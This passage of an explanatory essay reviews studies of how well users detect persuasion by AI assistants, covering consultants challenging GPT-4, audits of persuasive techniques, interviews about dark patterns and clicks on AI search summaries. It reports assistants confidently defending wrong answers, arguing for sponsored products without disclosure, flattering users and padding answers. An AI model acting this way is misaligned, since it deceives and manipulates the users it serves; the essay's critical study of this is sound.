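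A sceptical question can increase task load. A consultant who questions one doubtful figure can end up with a page of new ones. She may then give up because the reply convinces her or because she is tired of arguing, and the transcript can look much the same in both cases. Fortune (2026) reported that some consultants who asked AI to check its own work were convinced by its confident defence of a wrong answer.

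How much a user learns from "are you sure?" depends on whether the assistant defends right answers more often than wrong ones. If it defends right answers with probability *d*<sub>R</sub> and wrong answers with probability *d*<sub>W</sub>, a defence multiplies the odds that the answer is right by *d*<sub>R</sub>/*d*<sub>W</sub>. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the traveller gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, and that the assistant defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. After a defence, the chance that the answer is right is

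0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 71%.

A user who questions an assistant's answer and hears it defended has learned almost nothing about whether the answer is right. If a fluent defence raises her confidence to 85%, asking has made her judgment worse. An assistant that gave in to every objection would be just as uninformative, because it would abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones. Asking helps when the reply gives her something to look up elsewhere, such as the policy clause that covers cancellation. The researchers also recommend checking facts outside the chat.

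Downes (2026) criticises the study for using a model from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable position, as a business student might when a professor challenges her. He also thinks that a model told to validate its answer responds as people do to the same instruction. The model's age limits how far the results apply to current assistants, which may respond to challenges quite differently. His point about the instruction matters less to users, because a one-sided defence is a poor check even when their own wording invited it.

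The transcripts also can't show that a consultant's persistence caused the stronger defence. Consultants may have pushed hardest when GPT-4's first answer was weakest, and longer arguments leave room for more tactics. Classifying the tactics doesn't measure how far they changed anyone's mind.

#### Consultants who hardly questioned the output

Accounts of the research differ on how many consultants took part. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 rather than 72. MIT Sloan also reports 244 for a study in which Boston Consulting Group staff chose between a fictional company's three brands. The 72 may therefore be those among the 244 who tried to validate GPT-4's work. If so, about 70% did not try to validate it, and those who argued with GPT-4 were an unusually sceptical minority.

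In the wider study, Harvard's D3 Institute reports, 27% of participants handed the whole problem to the AI in one or two prompts. Of these, 44% (about 12% of all participants) submitted the result unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits. The researchers accept that full delegation may be efficient for routine tasks or tight deadlines, so these figures don't prove carelessness. Other consultants questioned the output at length and were sometimes persuaded anyway.

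### Persuasive techniques in ordinary answers

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, give reason to doubt that promotion will sound different enough from ordinary help for users to recognise it. They examined how often five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, used persuasive techniques without being asked to persuade. They took 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated subjects. A language model played the user in 15 styles, such as asking for advice, venting or arguing back.

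Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the answers using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 answers. Logical appeal was the most common, at 68.9% of answers, followed by framing (presenting information from a particular angle) at 34.3%. Encouragement appeared in 19.6% of all answers but 53.1% of those about mental health.

The near-universal figure is less informative than it seems because the list of techniques is so broad. An assistant that gives a reason for taking the metro is making a logical appeal, and most people would want a reason. Poungpeth and colleagues also point out that a message containing a technique is not necessarily persuasive. The comparison with people is more informative. Among 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions, 63.4% contained a technique and only 22.6% contained a logical appeal. People relied more on negative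 emotion and personal experience. Length may explain some of the difference, since a short comment has less room for techniques than a long answer.

The researchers also ran conversations in which they told the models to be as persuasive as possible. The table shows how often three techniques appeared; two of the figures are calculated from the reported changes. Reflective thinking means encouraging the user to think the matter through herself.

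| Technique | No instruction to persuade | Told to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 52.7% |
| Reflective thinking | 21.3% | 3.7% |

A logical appeal is only about 1.1 times as common when a model has instructions to persuade as when it has none, so noticing one gives the user almost no evidence of such instructions. Framing is a slightly better clue, at about 1.5 times as common. The clearest difference is that models told to persuade rarely encouraged users to reflect. But a busy reader is unlikely to notice that an answer lacks such encouragement, and most ordinary answers lack it too.

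This adds to the hidden-motive explanation, because typical sales tactics are poor warning signs if an assistant also uses them to explain a rail pass. The traveller would read reasons for the hotel, the metro line and the insurer, all in the same style. Being suspicious of every reason would exhaust her and lead her to discount a lot of sound advice.

The amount of persuasion also stayed about the same whether the simulated user argued, corrected the model or asked an open question. This seems to conflict with the consultant study, in which GPT-4 changed tactics as people pushed back. But the audit tested newer models and recorded only whether a technique was present, so it would miss a model using the same technique more forcefully. Its simulated users also had no investment decision to make and could not become tired or annoyed. Because the audit covers only what models write, it provides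 no evidence about how closely people read their responses.

### What users notice and what they miss

For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, nearly all of whom used language models at least several times a week. Each participant read 11 short scenarios, each with two possible replies from an assistant. One reply contained what the researchers call a dark pattern, a way of steering users that may be manipulative or deceptive. The other answered the same request without it. Before revealing this difference, the interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

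In one scenario, which closely resembles the insurance recommendation, a user asks what colour of light will help her fall asleep. The assistant recommends warm colours, then lists night lights for sale on Amazon. Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised this as manipulative, and only one of those 31 preferred the reply with the products. Far fewer noticed excessive flattery (17) or a needlessly long answer (19).

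In the book study, by contrast, detection averaged only 17.9% when the assistant argued for sponsored books without disclosure. Promotion was far easier to see in the interview, where participants could compare it with a clean version side by side, were asked to think about manipulation, and didn't have to choose a lamp. The interview and the book study also involved different products and kinds of promotion, so comparing them can't show how much each of these advantages contributed. Still, the comparison suggests that people can recognise embedded persuasion when asked to look for it, and that the low detection rates in the experiments don't simply reflect ignorance of sales tactics.

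Some participants missed the persuasion because they were concentrating on the answer. Shi and colleagues report that they paid little attention to politeness or subtle persuasion as long as they got the information they needed. In the scenario with the long answer, the assistant eventually solved the user's coding problem, and several participants said that "everything was fine". Others were irritated by the same reply, and one called it "pointless" and a waste of time. Participants were more likely to become suspicious when the assistant's behaviour interfered with the user's task.

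This is the closest users' own accounts come to confirming that a task setting lowers scrutiny. It also suggests that the best-integrated promotion would be the hardest to notice. A traveller who has to scroll past six paragraphs about insurance to reach the museum times has a reason to wonder why they are there, but she would have no such reason if the promotion were one sentence between two useful items.

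But the interviews can't establish that attention to the task was the cause. Participants were reading about somebody else's problem, so the researchers did not observe them working on problems of their own. People are also bad at reporting their own inattention. Someone who says everything was fine may have missed the padding, or seen it and not minded. Other participants gave different reasons for not objecting, such as regarding praise as normal for a chatbot or assuming the AI knew better than they did. These reasons fit the hidden-motive and trust explanations better than they fit a shortage of attention.

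The study also gives inconsistent totals, so its overall recognition rate is not reliable. It reports that participants recognised 310 of the 374 dark patterns, or 82.9%, but elsewhere gives an average of about 7.5 out of 11 per person, which would make roughly 255. The contrast between obvious product links and subtle flattery is large enough to hold despite this discrepancy.

In 57 of the 310 reported cases, participants still preferred the reply they had identified as manipulative. One thought recommending Amazon products made sense because so many people shop there. Another knew an estimate of her IQ was flattering but wanted a definite number anyway.

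### Opening the sources

Many assistants and AI search tools link to sources, so users can easily start verifying a claim. The best available records of whether they do so come from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on some search pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing a summary.

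The data probably come from the same people as an earlier Pew Research Center analysis of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025, so the two are not independent evidence. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports 68,879 searches, of which 12,593 produced a summary.

The 1% figure doesn't measure how often people verify important claims. Someone who wants to know when a film came out has little reason to open a source, and even without a summary people clicked on a result in only 15% of visits. Others may have checked by running a second search or visiting a site they already knew. The researchers also recorded no more than three cited sources for each summary, so they may have missed some clicks. Reading a search summary also differs from working with an assistant for twenty minutes on an itinerary. The assistant's user may have more at stake but may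 also be less willing to stop and read another page.

The gap between 8% and 15% is better evidence that summaries replace visits to other sites. But Google chooses which searches receive a summary, and the searches a summary can answer may be ones people would not have pursued further anyway. That explanation is less likely because the gap remained after the researchers allowed for key features of the queries, though features they did not measure could still matter.

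Opening a source is worthwhile because a citation can be wrong. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a 2026 audit, reports that chatbots instructed to cite the sources they consulted gave at least one link in 84.7% to 98.3% of responses, depending on the model. It also cites other research in which the sources often failed to support the claims beside them. One person Shi and colleagues interviewed had often found that a link's content didn't match what ChatGPT had told her.

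A link can act as a peripheral cue, making an answer more convincing even to users who never open it. Advertising links seem to have done this for some participants in the chatbot advertising experiment. In the traveller's case, a link to the insurer's own website might make the recommendation look well supported but lead only to more promotion.

### What people say and what the records show

After seeing the manipulative replies, some interviewees said they would stay vigilant and double-check facts with other sources. That seems optimistic given the click records. But those records come from different people using different systems, so they don't show that any interviewee failed to do what she said. The interviews and the click records also measure different things, so both could be accurate.

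In Pew's browsing data, 58% of the 900 participants, or about 520 people, saw at least one AI summary that month. They made 12,593 searches that produced a summary, an average of 24 each. If 1% of these searches led someone to open a cited source, that happened about 126 times. At most about a quarter of these people therefore opened a cited source, and fewer if some did so repeatedly. A person with 24 such searches who opened a source after only one of them could still truthfully say that she sometimes checks AI answers.

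A user who checks one answer in 24 is well protected against embedded persuasion if she picks the one that promotes something, but hardly at all if she picks one that merely looks odd. The interviewees mentioned one-sided or overly agreeable answers as reasons to check, but interviews can reveal only how users think they choose. Click records show how often people opened a source but not what prompted them. Neither kind of evidence shows whether users tend to check recommendations that someone else profits from.

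The records also do not show how task load affects scrutiny. A traveller who never opens the insurer's policy may have been too busy, trusted the assistant, thought insurance too minor to bother with, or already known the company, and the log would look the same in each case. Anthropic's classifier did not measure how busy users were, and the browsing records do not show what else people had to do that day. Even a log that recorded workload would not by itself show that workload changed how carefully people read, because people who choose complicated work differ from those who ask for quick facts.
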